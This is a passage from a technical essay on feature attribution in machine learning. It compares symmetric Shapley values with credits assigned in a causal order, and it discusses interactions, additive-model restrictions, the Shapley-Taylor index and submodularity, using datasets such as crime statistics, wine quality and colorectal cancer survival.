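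Poor training of this kind can't explain the whole excess in the crime data. An additive model of both features can represent any model of one of them, so neither feature alone should explain more than the additive model's 10.83%. Even if both reached that limit, they would add up to 21.66%, about one point less than the pair explains. Better single-feature models could therefore shrink W from 5.90 points to about 1, but they couldn't remove it unless the additive model was also poorly trained. Sampling error could still account for that remaining point.

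### Thousands of pairs

Kelen and colleagues also measured W for every pair of features in the four public datasets: 7,626 pairs in the crime data, 3,240 in the superconductor data, and 91 each in the air quality and garment worker data. They write that W is positive for "a large portion of the pairs" in the crime data, but they give no percentage for any dataset.

Their histograms show the approximate range of W as a share of the target's variance. It runs from about −30% to 10% in the crime data, from about −10% to 10% in the garment data, and from roughly zero to 15% in the air quality data. In the superconductor data it runs from about −60% to roughly zero, so a feature that comes second there seldom gains much and often loses a lot.

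The models were poorly trained on the air-quality data, which look most favourable to late features. Kelen and colleagues report a correction only for the additive models. But a single-feature model is the same whether or not it has to be additive, so better single-feature models would lower the ordinary W as well.

Some positive values remain under additive models in the crime and garment data, and Kelen and colleagues attribute them to noise from the small number of rows. The same noise affects the unrestricted models, so some of the positive pairs in the crime data are probably due to chance.

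Kelen and colleagues divided the 124 crime features into 13 groups by subject, such as income, education and housing. Between these groups, W ranges from about −50% to roughly zero. Interactions among features within a group no longer count towards W, and broad groups overlap a lot. A group introduced late is therefore less likely to gain credit than a single feature introduced late.

### Replication in intensive-care data

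Li, Bouma and Dhali (2026), in *When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?*, ran a check that the crime pair lacks. They tested 351 pairs of measurements for synergy in intensive-care patients, whom they split into two halves of 6,000. In the first half, 51 pairs passed a test that compares the measured synergy with the synergy in shuffled data, after a correction to limit false positives. Of these, 36 also passed in the second half, about a tenth of all the pairs tested. One of these 36 pairs was a patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness, and the oxygen pressure in the blood. This pair had the strongest synergy in the full data, at only 0.0127 bits.

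W in bits is synergy minus redundancy, so synergy alone doesn't show that a later feature gains credit. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, two features have additive effects on the log-odds of the outcome. By the measure they use, which comes from Williams and Beer, 52% of the joint information is synergy and 48% is redundancy. Each feature therefore gets 48% alone and 52% when it comes second, a gain of only 4 percentage points. Some of the 36 replicated pairs may have more redundancy than synergy, in which case the later feature would lose credit.

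*Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) directly compares synergy and redundancy in answers to an empathy questionnaire. In the analysis of all 28 questions, synergy exceeded redundancy in 71% of pairs. On average, synergy made up 23% of the information and redundancy 18%. Redundancy was higher among questions from the same part of the questionnaire. These results suggest a positive W is common in at least some real data, although questionnaire answers have no obvious causal order.

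### Wine and house prices

König and colleagues compared what each feature adds when it comes last with what it explains alone. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. Their results therefore depend less on how the data happened to be split than the results from the crime data do.

The first dataset has 6,496 wines with quality ratings and ten chemical and physical measurements. Residual sugar alone is a weak predictor of quality, but it is one of the most useful features when added last. The main reason is that sugar makes wine denser. Denser wines get lower ratings, but among wines of the same density, sweeter ones get higher ratings. The two effects partly cancel when only one of the features is used, just as sending more fire engines to larger fires partly hides how much they reduce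 damage.

The correlations reported by König and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Quality has a correlation of −0.03 with sugar and −0.30 with density, and sugar and density have a correlation of 0.55. In a linear model of quality with both features, sugar explains about 0.1% of the variance alone and 2.6% when added after density. Sugar affects density, so the causal order puts sugar first. Sugar then gets 0.1% and density gets 11.5%, compared with 9% for density alone. This is the same effect as in the noise-cancelling example from Kelen and colleagues, but much weaker.

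Citric acidity shows the opposite pattern. It is one of the best predictors of quality when used alone, but it adds almost nothing when added last because it overlaps with other features, especially volatile acidity.

The second dataset, house prices in 20,433 Californian districts, contains both effects. Longitude and latitude are each of limited use alone, but together they give the exact location. Ocean proximity is informative alone but adds little once a model has the coordinates, because they determine it. A natural order would therefore be longitude, latitude and then ocean proximity. In this order, one would expect latitude to gain credit from coming after longitude, and ocean proximity to lose credit from coming after both.

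Other features can also change the direction of a contribution. Martin and Haufe predicted the level of the protein PKA from the levels of seven others. On its own, a high level of the protein PKC slightly raised the predicted level of PKA. PKC's Shapley values were mixed or even negative, which Martin and Haufe attribute to collider bias. They didn't compute ordered credits for these data.

### Download speeds in a mobile network

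The mobile network data are the closest match to the use for which Kelen and colleagues studied ordered credit. Performance measurements arrive every 15 minutes and configuration data once a day. With the help of experts, Kelen and colleagues sorted the 78 features into ten groups and drew a causal graph of the groups. The graph allows 1,134 orders of the groups, or one in every 3,200 possible orders.

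A group's credit depends only on which groups come before it, not on their order, so they didn't have to train a model for each of the 1,134 orders. Those orders begin with only 62 different sets of groups, so 62 models were enough, compared with 1,023 for an ordinary Shapley value. The reduction can be much larger. Companeetz and colleagues used a network called *Child*, which allows 741 billion causal orders, but each feature has only about 2,000 different sets of predecessors on average. Their experiments measured computing time and approximation error on data generated from the network, so they don't test whether late features gain credit.

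In the mobile network, the features reduce the variance of download speed from 93.35 to 41.28, so the groups share a credit of 52.07.

| Group of features | Credit |
|---|---|
| Cell load | 15.38 |
| Radio spectrum | 14.10 |
| Capabilities of users' devices | 5.55 |
| Channel quality | 4.99 |
| Load of neighbouring cells | 4.08 |
| Interference | 3.76 |
| Path loss | 2.10 |
| Dimensioning | 1.59 |
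| Timing advance | 0.53 |
| Antennas and modulation | 0.00 |

Spectrum gets nearly three times as much credit as channel quality, even though channel quality is an immediate cause of what the customer experiences and spectrum is a more distant one. Only 2.80 of the 52.07, about 5%, requires interactions between groups. The test set has nearly two million rows, so sampling error is much less of a concern than in the crime data.

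Kelen and colleagues don't report what each group explains alone, so nobody can tell from these credits whether any late group received more than it would have alone. A small total could still matter for a group with little credit of its own, such as dimensioning. The data are also proprietary, so others can't calculate the missing values.

Kelen and colleagues conclude that the small interactions indicate "a correct causal order and lack of confounders". This doesn't follow, because the 2.80 is the difference between two models that both use all ten groups, so it would be the same if every arrow in the causal graph were reversed. They also mention that the groups' credits differ little between the two kinds of model, but that would be true in many wrong orders too if the groups hardly interact.

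### Genes and tumour stage

van de Wiel and colleagues give an example in which the order seems to do what its users want. They studied 845 patients with colorectal cancer, of whom 253 relapsed or died during the study. Their model predicts relapse-free survival from gene data, tumour stage, age, sex and the site of the tumour. As in their small example with genes, disease state and age, the only restriction on the order is that genes come before the stage.

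The credit to divide among the features comes from the C-index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the fraction of patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who relapsed earlier. The best model, a random forest adapted to gene data, scored 0.754 on 169 patients it had not seen. Guessing scores 0.5, which leaves 0.254 to divide among the features.

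| Feature | Shapley value | Credit with genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Sex | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour site | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The order moves credit from the stage to the genes, much as it favoured ancestors in the census data of Frye and colleagues. The genes would look far less important under the usual test in clinical research, which is to remove them and retrain the model. Doing so lowers the C-index only from 0.754 to 0.731, because the stage and the other features carry much of the same information.

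The stage's stand-alone credit is missing here too, so its 0.062 can't be compared with what it would get as the only predictor, but the two columns allow a weaker comparison. All three of the model's gene features come before the stage in a quarter of all orders. For its Shapley value to be 0.091, the stage must add about 0.10 on average in the other three quarters. It therefore adds less when it follows all the genes, as expected if it shares information with them.

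Part of this redundancy is deliberate. To help the model capture the effect that genes have through tumour stage, van de Wiel and colleagues included a prediction of the stage, computed from the patients' gene activity, as one of the three gene features. Its credit rises from 0.025 to 0.048 when genes come first, more than half of the total gain for the genes. Without this feature, the shift might have been smaller.

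The same shift appears in two other types of model, a linear model and one that combines a decision tree with linear gene effects.

| Model | Genes, Shapley | Genes, ordered | Stage, Shapley | Stage, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.130 | 0.173 | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Tree with linear gene effects | 0.122 | 0.170 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| Linear model | 0.075 | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.058 |

In the linear model, the order even reverses the ranking of genes and stage. The agreement among the three models makes it less likely that the shift is specific to one of them, but all three were tested on the same 169 patients. van de Wiel and colleagues test whether each feature's credit is associated with survival, but they give no error bars for the shift itself. They also warn against reading the credits as causal effects without further assumptions. The 0.173 measures how much the genes help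 to rank patients by risk, not what would happen if a treatment changed the genes' activity.

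## Restricting the model to a sum of single-feature functions

An analyst who wants to keep the causal order can change the model instead. Kelen and colleagues propose computing ordered credits with a generalized additive model (GAM), which predicts the target by adding functions of one feature each, such as f1(age) + f2(income). Each function can have any shape, but a GAM can't represent an effect that depends on two features jointly, such as their product.

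They argue that interactions "cannot be attributed cleanly to any of the involved variables", but that causal knowledge gives a reason to credit shared information to the earlier feature. A GAM excludes interactions but keeps the shared information.

For a set S of features, the restricted prediction Eʳ[T | S] is the sum of single-feature functions that leaves the least variance of T unexplained. It explains

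Lʳ(S) = Var(T) − Var(T − Eʳ[T | S]),

and the restricted interaction term is Wʳ = Lʳ(X1, X2) − Lʳ(X1) − Lʳ(X2). For a single feature, the restriction makes no difference, so Lʳ(X) = L(X). Stand-alone credits therefore stay the same, and only the credits of later features can change.

Gradient-boosted trees become a GAM if each tree may use only one feature, because the trees that use a given feature then add up to a function of that feature alone. LightGBM, the program Kelen and colleagues used, has a setting for this.

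### Independent features

Kelen and colleagues prove that independent features get the same credit from a GAM in either order (their Theorem A). Suppose an analyst predicts T with f(X1) + g(X2), for any two functions f and g. The variance of T then falls by

[2Cov(T, f) − Var(f)] + [2Cov(T, g) − Var(g)] − 2Cov(f, g).

The first bracket is the reduction from using f alone, and the second is the reduction from using g alone. If X1 and X2 are independent, f and g have zero covariance, so the last term is zero. The analyst can then choose f and g separately to maximize each bracket. The maximum values are L(X1) and L(X2), so Lʳ(X1, X2) = L(X1) + L(X2) and Wʳ is zero. The argument extends to any number of mutually independent features.

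The table shows how this changes the earlier examples when X1 comes first.

| Target | Credits, any model | Credits, GAM | Left unexplained by the GAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of a sum | 32 and 96 | 32 and 32 | 64 |
| Exclusive-or, fair coins | 0 and 1/4 | 0 and 0 | 1/4 |
| Product, means of 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Product, means of 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Product, means of 5 | 25 and 26 | 25 and 25 | 1 |

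For the square of a sum, the best additive prediction is 4X1² + 4X2². It omits the cross term 8X1X2, which has a variance of 64. For exclusive-or and the centred product, the best additive prediction is a constant, so the credits are equal only because the GAM explains nothing. Someone who saw only these credits would conclude that neither switch in the hallway affects the light. The last row is the most favourable case, since the GAM removes the difference between the features and loses only 1/51 of the variance.

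### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the term −2Cov(f, g) no longer disappears. Let F1(X1) + F2(X2) be the best additive prediction, and put F1 and F2 in place of f and g. The expression then equals Lʳ(X1, X2). The first bracket can't exceed L(X1), because no function of X1 explains more of T than E[T | X1] does, and the second can't exceed L(X2) for the same reason. This leaves

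Wʳ ≤ −2Cov(F1, F2),

which is Theorem B of Kelen and colleagues. If the covariance is zero or positive, the later feature can't get more than its stand-alone credit.

The theorem also holds for blocks of features, so it covers a late feature and all its predecessors. But the covariance has to come from a GAM trained on exactly those features, so an analyst has to recheck it for each set of predecessors.

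The square of X1 + X2 illustrates the benefit. X1 weakly causes X2, with a correlation of 0.2, and the ordered credits without this restriction were 4.15 for X1 and 7.37 for X2. A GAM can't represent the pure interaction, which has a variance of 3.54, so X2's credit drops to 3.83 while X1 keeps its 4.15. X1, the root cause, now gets slightly more than the 3.99 that symmetric Shapley values would give each feature with the same GAM.

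The theorem doesn't rule out the noise-cancelling example because the covariance of the two features is strongly negative. The prediction is 5X1 + 5X2, and the covariance of X1 and X2 is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. The covariance of 5X1 and 5X2 is therefore 25 · (−0.99) = −24.75, and the theorem guarantees only that Wʳ is at most 49.5, which is no constraint when the target's total variance is 1. The actual Wʳ is about 0.98. The target is already a sum of single-feature functions, so restricting the model to such sums changes nothing, and the second feature still gets 99% of the credit.

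The decomposition by König and colleagues explains the difference between 49.5 and 0.98. In a GAM with two features, Wʳ equals −2Cov(F1, F2) minus the variance in each feature's part that the other feature can predict. Here that variance is 24.26 for each part, or 48.52 in total, and 49.5 − 48.52 = 0.98. Theorem B omits this second term, so a negative covariance doesn't prove that the later feature gains. For example, with coefficients of 1 and −0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, the bound is +0.1 but Wʳ is −0.15.

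Kelen and colleagues call their noise-cancelling example unnatural, but König and colleagues give a more ordinary one. Students earn four exam points for doing their homework and two for attending a review session, and those who did their homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone explains none of the variance in scores, because the students who attend have mostly not done their homework, and the points they lose on average exactly offset the two they gain. Once homework is known, attendance explains 0.75 of a total variance of 3. A GAM fits these data perfectly, so restricting the model to a GAM doesn't remove attendance's gain from being introduced later. Here the gain seems deserved, since attending the session raises the score.

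### A GAM for every set of features

Even when the full model is additive, a feature introduced later can receive more credit than when used alone. In the currency trader example, X1 is the amount held and X2 is the change in the exchange rate. We can add the profit itself as a third feature, X3 = X1 · X2. The target is the change in the trader's bank balance, which equals the profit. The model f = X3 is a GAM because it uses a single feature. But once X1 and X2 are known, the expected prediction is X1 · X2. The credits in the order (X1, X2, X3) are therefore 0, 1 and 0, so X2 again receives all the credit.

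Kelen and colleagues avoid this by training a separate GAM for each set of features they need. The best GAM for X1 and X2 explains nothing, so these two root causes each get a credit of 0, and the profit, the most immediate cause, gets 1. This removes X2's excess credit, but the restriction can defeat the purpose of the order when root causes act through a feature that combines them.

### The cost in accuracy

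In the crime data, a GAM using age and marriage explains 10.83% of the variance, compared with 22.70% for an unrestricted model using the same two features.

| Model and order | Credit of age | Credit of marriage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, age first | 7.58% | 15.12% | included in the credits |
| Unrestricted, marriage first | 13.48% | 9.22% | included in the credits |
| GAM, age first | 7.58% | 3.25% | 11.87% |
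| GAM, marriage first | 1.61% | 9.22% | 11.87% |

With the GAM, each feature receives less credit when introduced second, as expected for two strongly correlated features. But more than half of what the pair explains is no longer credited to either feature. Across all pairs in the crime data, Kelen and colleagues found that most of the positive interaction terms disappeared under the restriction.

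Kelen and colleagues also compared GAMs with unrestricted models that use all the features. The next table gives the share of variance that each leaves unexplained. The middle column shows models that allow interactions within random groups of features, with six features per group in the crime and superconductor data and three in the other two datasets.

| Data | GAM | GAM of random groups | Unrestricted model |
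|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.406 | 0.374 | 0.380 |
| Air quality | 0.833 | 0.734 | 0.625 |
| Superconductors | 0.178 | 0.119 | 0.098 |
| Garment workers | 0.615 | 0.576 | 0.553 |

The loss in explained variance varies a lot between datasets. In the crime data, the GAM explains 59% of the variance and the unrestricted model 62%. This loss is much smaller than for the single pair, probably because some of the other 122 features can substitute for the missing interaction. In the air quality data, the GAM explains 17% and the unrestricted model 37%, so the GAM's credits account for less than half of the variance the features can explain.

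Random grouping recovers about half of the gap in the air quality data, 63% in the garment data and 73% in the superconductor data. The superconductor result is surprising because only about 6% of the 3,240 feature pairs end up in the same group. Many of these features overlap heavily, so a random group probably often contains substitutes for both members of an interacting pair.

In the crime data, the grouped model does better than the unrestricted one. The best possible unrestricted model would do at least as well as the best grouped one, because it can represent anything a grouped model can. The difference must come from imperfect training or the small test set, which also make the GAM's loss of 0.026 uncertain.

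Groups chosen by subject fit a causal graph better than random groups do. With the 13 subject groups in the crime data, the unexplained share is 0.386, which recovers about four fifths of the gap. With the ten groups in the mobile network data, it is 0.472, compared with 0.442 for an unrestricted model. Each group gets the credit for any interaction between its members, so that credit doesn't have to be divided among them. But an engineer who needs to know which setting within a group is at fault does have to divide it, and then faces the original problem again.

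Other comparisons also show losses in accuracy that range from negligible to modest. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Its black-box model reaches 0.917 and a GAM reaches 0.900. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scores 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, an unrestricted tree model. Explainable boosting machines are GAMs that can also include functions of two features, so this result may understate how much accuracy a strict GAM loses.

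### Explaining a different model

If a bank refuses a loan using a model with interactions, the applicant wants to know why that model led to the refusal, but the credits from a GAM explain a different model. The two models can differ greatly on a single prediction. In the square of a sum, the full model predicts 16 at x1 = x2 = 1, while the best GAM predicts 4 + 4 = 8. Since 8 is also the average, the GAM gives both features zero credit, even though the full model's prediction is twice the average.

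Kelen and colleagues report the missing part as an interaction share, the difference between what an unrestricted model and a GAM explain. In the mobile network data, the groups' credits under the GAM add up to 49.27, and the interaction share of 2.80 brings the total to 52.07, the full reduction in variance. The efficiency axiom therefore holds again if the interaction share counts as a separate entry.

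König and colleagues prove that the best GAM for the target is also the best additive approximation of the optimal unrestricted predictor. The GAM's credits therefore describe the additive part of that predictor, and the interaction share is the variance of the rest. A bank's model won't be optimal, but an analyst can follow Kelen and colleagues' suggestion to set T = f(X) and train the GAM on the model's outputs instead of the real outcomes. The credits and the interaction share then add up to the variance of the model's output. If the features are independent, the analyst doesn't need to train a GAM. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* proves that the best additive summary then comes from the model's partial dependence curves, which give the average prediction at each value of one feature.

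The interaction share is a single number for the whole dataset, and Kelen and colleagues leave dividing it among the features to further work. Comparing credits with and without the restriction gives some hints. Dimensioning's credit is 1.59 with the unrestricted models and 0.84 with the GAMs, so nearly half of it came from interactions with groups that entered earlier. Channel quality's credit rises from 4.99 to 5.26 with the GAMs, which can happen when a feature substitutes for an interaction between its predecessors, as the trader's profit did. Kelen and colleagues suggest that experts could use such differences to find interactions they didn't expect.

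### Listing interactions as separate entries

Another remedy keeps the model and gives interactions their own entries in the explanation. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, define such an explanation for groups of up to k features. With k = 2, each feature i gets v(i) − v(∅), the amount it adds when nothing else is known. Each pair gets

v(P ∪ {i, j}) − v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P ∪ {j}) + v(P),

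averaged over all orders of the features, where P is the set of features that come before both i and j. This is the amount by which the pair's joint effect differs from the sum of its separate effects.

For the square of a sum, v(∅) = 8, v(1) = 4x1² + 4, v(2) = 4x2² + 4 and v(1, 2) = 4(x1 + x2)². The entries are therefore

- 4x1² − 4 for X1
- 4x2² − 4 for X2
- 8x1x2 for the pair.

At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the model predicts 36, which is 28 above the average.

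| Method | X1 | X2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 first | +12 | +16 | none |
| Symmetric Shapley values | +20 | +8 | none |
| Shapley-Taylor index | +12 | 0 | +16 |

The squares of the three entries average 32, 32 and 64 over all points, matching the GAM's credits and its unexplained remainder. But the index explains the full model and gives the size and sign of the interaction for every prediction.

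In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) derive the same entries from Shapley values. They prove that a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its own effect, half of each interaction it has with one other feature, a third of each interaction it has with two others, and so on. Their n-Shapley values separate out the interactions of up to n features. With two features and n = 2, the pair's entry is again 16, and each feature's entry is its Shapley value minus half of that: 20 − 8 = 12 for X1 and 8 − 8 = 0 for X2.

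The two methods disagree when a model contains interactions of more features than the explanation allows. For the parity of three fair bits, take a point where the parity is 1, which is 1/2 above the average. With entries for single bits and pairs only, the Shapley-Taylor index gives 0 to each bit and 1/6 to each pair, while the n-Shapley values give −1/12 to each bit and 1/4 to each pair. Both sets of entries add up to 1/2, but no bit has an effect on its own. Dhamdhere and colleagues rule out nonzero entries for single bits in this case with an axiom that lets an interaction affect the entries for smaller groups only if those groups have the largest size allowed.

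An explanation that included every pair of the 124 crime features would have 7,626 pair entries. Interactions among more features are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested a checkerboard pattern, which contains a single interaction among all the features it uses. They could estimate it precisely for three features, but for seven they would have needed an impractical number of samples. With too few samples, their estimates included nonexistent interactions among smaller groups of features.

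A GAM with functions of two features includes the pair entries in the model. Plots of these functions are supposed to make such models easy to inspect. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that common methods learn functions too irregular to check against existing knowledge of the subject, and restricts each function to a simple bell shape. On six datasets, the restricted model was about as accurate as a standard GAM and nearly as accurate as GAMs with unrestricted pair functions.

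Correlated features are a problem for separate entries too. Bordt and von Luxburg consider f = x1 + x2, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The expected prediction given x1 alone is (1 + ρ)x1, so the entries for the features are (1 + ρ)x1 and (1 + ρ)x2. The pair gets −ρ(x1 + x2), which corrects for the information the features share, although the model contains no interaction. *InstaSHAP* (2025) warns that entries for correlated features can mix synergy with redundancy. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) adds that a negative entry doesn't reveal whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off.

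The crime pair has both interaction and redundancy. If the value function is explained variance, the Shapley-Taylor entries are L(X1), L(X2) and W, or 7.58%, 9.22% and 5.90%, where W is the interaction minus the redundancy. With age first, the GAM and the interaction share give 7.58%, 3.25% and 11.87%, which subtracts the redundancy from the later feature's credit and keeps the interaction separate. The Shapley-Taylor index does not depend on the causal order. For two exact copies that each explain a variance of 4, its entries are 4, 4 and −4, whichever copy came first.

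## What the examples share and what they show about symmetry

For each case, the table compares what the later feature gets when used alone, when introduced second, and under symmetric Shapley values.

| Case | Alone | Second | Shapley value | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 4 | 0 | 2 | Shared information |
| Exclusive-or, fair coins | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Interaction |
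| Square of a sum | 32 | 96 | 64 | Interaction |
| Square of a sum, X2 = X1 + 2Y | 103.68 | 96 | 99.84 | Shared information slightly outweighs interaction |
| Product, means of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Interaction |
| Noise-cancelling pair | 0.0099 | 0.9901 | 0.5 | Each feature cancels the other's noise |
| Glucose after breakfast | 50.5% | 67.1% | 58.8% | Breakfast accounts for noise in glucose |
| Crime, marriage after age | 9.22% | 15.12% | 12.17% | Interaction outweighs shared information |

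In every row, the Shapley value is halfway between the feature's stand-alone credit and its credit when introduced second, because coming second adds W to the stand-alone credit and the Shapley value adds W/2. So a feature that gains from coming second also gets more than its stand-alone credit under the symmetric rule.

Nearly identical credits can have different causes. The second feature gets all the credit in the exclusive-or example and 99% of it in the noise-cancelling pair, but a GAM removes the surplus only in the exclusive-or example.

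### From pairs to many features

The Shapley-Taylor index describes two exact copies with the entries 4, 4 and −4. With two features, these entries are what game theorists call dividends, an idea that Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, traces to a 1959 paper by John Harsanyi. The dividend d(S) of a set S is what S is worth beyond the dividends of all its smaller subsets. For explained variance,

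- d(i) = L(Xi)
- d(i, j) = L(Xi, Xj) − L(Xi) − L(Xj), which is W
- d(i, j, k) = L(Xi, Xj, Xk) − L(Xi, Xj) − L(Xi, Xk) − L(Xj, Xk) + L(Xi) + L(Xj) + L(Xk),

and so on for larger sets. The value of any set is then the sum of the dividends of all the sets inside it.

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set, while a fixed order gives the whole dividend to the member that comes last. Dehez includes a short proof of the fixed-order result. The value of a set is the sum of the dividends of all its subsets, so introducing feature i after the set P adds the dividends of the sets that contain i and otherwise only members of P. These are exactly the sets in which i comes last.

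Take three independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

T = X1X2 + X1X3 + X2X3.

No feature explains any variance alone. Each pair explains the variance of its own product, which is 1, and all three features together explain 3, so each pair has a dividend of 1 and all other dividends are zero. If the analyst knows only that X1 must come before X2, three orders remain.

| Order | Credit of X1 | Credit of X2 | Credit of X3 |
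|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1/3 | 5/3 | 1 |

Under symmetric Shapley values, each feature would get 1. Because X1 must come before X2, X1 loses its half of their dividend to X2. X1 also loses 1/6 to X3, although the analyst has imposed no order on that pair. The constraint on X1 and X2 leaves three possible orders, and X3 comes after X1 in two of them, so X3 gets two thirds of their dividend instead of half. X3 loses the same 1/6 to X2, which comes after X3 in two of the three orders, so X3's total is still 1.

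When features are independent, no dividend of explained variance can be negative. Owen and Prieur use a standard decomposition that splits the output's variance into one non-negative component for each set of inputs. These components are the dividends, and a feature's Shapley value is the sum of the components for the sets that contain it, each divided by the size of its set. So with any number of independent features, each feature gets at least its stand-alone credit in every order, and moving it earlier never increases its credit.

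Dependent features can have negative dividends, and then the sign of a single dividend doesn't show whether a late feature gains credit. An analyst has to add up all the dividends the feature completes. For example, if three exact copies each explain 4 alone, each pair has a dividend of −4, but the dividend of all three is +4. The last copy gets 4 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 0, which is correct because it adds nothing to the other two.

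### Diminishing returns

Submodularity, or diminishing returns, keeps late features from gaining credit in linear regression. It does the same for explained variance in general, where it requires

L(Q ∪ {i}) − L(Q) ≤ L(P ∪ {i}) − L(P) whenever P is part of Q and i is in neither.

When P is empty, the right-hand side is the feature's stand-alone credit, so no set of predecessors can raise its credit above that amount. Every order then works as its users intend, because moving a feature towards the front cannot lower its credit.

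Submodularity of L is sufficient but not necessary to keep each feature's credit from exceeding what it gets alone. Suppose that three features all contain the same signal A, with variance 1, and that each also contains its own random sign, +1 or −1. Let the target be A plus the product of the three signs. Each feature explains 1 alone, any two also explain 1, and all three explain 2. In the order (X1, X2, X3), the credits are 1, 0 and 1. X3 adds 1 after X1 and X2 but 0 after X1 alone, so L isn't submodular. Yet no feature gets more than its stand-alone credit of 1 in any order. A feature gets more than its stand-alone credit only when W is positive between it and its whole set of predecessors.

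In linear regression, a feature's gain in R² is the squared correlation between the target and the part of that feature that its predecessors can't predict. A conditional suppressor is a variable that can strengthen this correlation when added to the predecessors. In *Submodular meets Spectral*, Das and Kempe (2011) cite their own 2008 result linking the absence of conditional suppressors to submodularity.

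*Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) states that explained variance is submodular if and only if learning one variable never increases another's conditional correlation with the target. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if T = X1 + X2, where the features are independent and have equal variance, X2 alone has a correlation of 0.71 with T. Once X1 is known, X2 determines the rest of T, so the conditional correlation is 1. It rises only because X1 has removed half of the variance to be explained. X2 still explains half of the total variance in either order, so R² is submodular.

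The same work calls the absence of suppressors a "rather strong" condition. Das and Kempe also call it strong, so they use a submodularity ratio to measure how far R² is from being submodular. For a group of features added to a model, they divide the sum of the gains in R² from adding each feature separately by the gain from adding them all together. The ratio is the lowest result over all groups and starting models, and R² is submodular when it is at least 1. For the noise-cancelling pair it is 0.0198, because the features explain 0.0099 of the variance each and all of it together.

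Das and Kempe also prove that the joint R² is at most the sum of the stand-alone R² values divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix. This eigenvalue approaches zero as the features approach linear dependence. With two features it equals 1 − |ρ|, which gives the bound found by Shieh. In Das and Kempe's experiments on two real datasets and a synthetic one, the correlation matrices were close to singular, but the submodularity ratios were much larger than the smallest eigenvalues. The features in those datasets therefore departed from diminishing returns much less than their correlations alone would have allowed.

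These results are for linear regression. If nonlinear models are allowed and the features are independent, L is submodular only if the target is a sum of single-feature functions plus noise, because every interaction adds a positive dividend.

### What symmetry and efficiency each require

Kelen and colleagues write that the effects in their three examples are "artifacts of relaxing symmetry itself". The axioms allow a direct test of this claim. With two features, linearity means that the credit of X1 has the form

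a·L(X1) + b·L(X2) + c·L(X1, X2)

for some constants a, b and c. If X1 never adds anything, then L(X1) = 0 and L(X1, X2) = L(X2), and nullity requires a credit of zero. This forces b = −c, so the credit of X1 is a·L(X1) + c·[L(X1, X2) − L(X2)]. The credit of X2 has the same form with its own constants. Efficiency requires the two credits to add up to L(X1, X2), and this is possible for every value function only if they are

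X1: L(X1) + c·W, X2: L(X2) + (1 − c)·W.

Linearity, nullity and efficiency leave only one choice, the constant c that divides W. Monotonicity keeps c between 0 and 1, because outside that range one feature would get negative credit when neither explains anything alone but the two together explain something. The attribution follows the order (X1, X2) when c = 0 and the order (X2, X1) when c = 1, and it is the Shapley value when c = 1/2.

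The general theorem comes from Weber's *Probabilistic values for games* (1988), which studies what each of Shapley's axioms contributes. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives the steps for any number of players. Linearity, monotonicity and a slightly stronger form of nullity make each player's credit a weighted average of what it adds to different sets. These three axioms don't require the weights of different players to be related. Efficiency then holds exactly when all the players' weights come from a single probability distribution over orders. Monderer and Samet, in *Variations on the shapley value*, survey this and other families of rules that result from changing the axioms.

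No choice of c lets both features keep their stand-alone credit when W isn't zero. If W is positive, the credits must add up to more than L(X1) + L(X2), so at least one feature gets more than it would alone. This surplus results from efficiency, and symmetry affects only how it is divided. Sundararajan and Najmi describe efficiency as "part of the framing of the attribution problem", because the aim is to account for the whole prediction. An analyst who wants to avoid the surplus has to leave W out of the features' credits, for example by listing it separately.

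Kelen and colleagues are right about a different part of the effect, the unequal credits. X1 and X2 have identical roles in the square of a sum, and their credits of 32 and 96 differ only because the analyst dropped symmetry. Their complaint that X2 gets more credit than it would as the only predictor also applies to the Shapley value, which gives each feature 64, compared with 32 when used alone. They explain elsewhere in the paper that SHAP divides an interaction evenly, while an asymmetric value gives it to the last feature.

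Game theorists met the same problem when they treated equal players unequally. In 1953, Shapley considered assigning each player a weight, which he thought of as bargaining ability, and dividing every dividend in proportion to the weights. According to Dehez, Guillermo Owen noticed in 1968 that raising a player's weight can reduce that player's payoff, which Dehez calls an "embarrassing fact" under this interpretation. This can happen because a larger weight brings a larger share of every dividend, including the negative ones. In terms of orders, a larger weight makes the player more likely to arrive late. Shapley's weights were thus supposed to reward a player by moving it towards the back, while causal orders are supposed to reward a feature by moving it to the front. Neither works in general, because the sign of the dividends determines which position is better. Monderer, Samet and Shapley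 proved in 1992 that a larger weight is sure to help only in games where players never add less as the group grows.

Dehez also mentions a 2006 proposal by Guillaume Haeringer, in which a larger weight increases a player's share of positive dividends and reduces its share of negative ones. A similar rule for ordered features would give a set's dividend to its first member if positive and to its last if negative. This rule would always favour the first feature, which would get all the credit both in exclusive-or and between exact copies.

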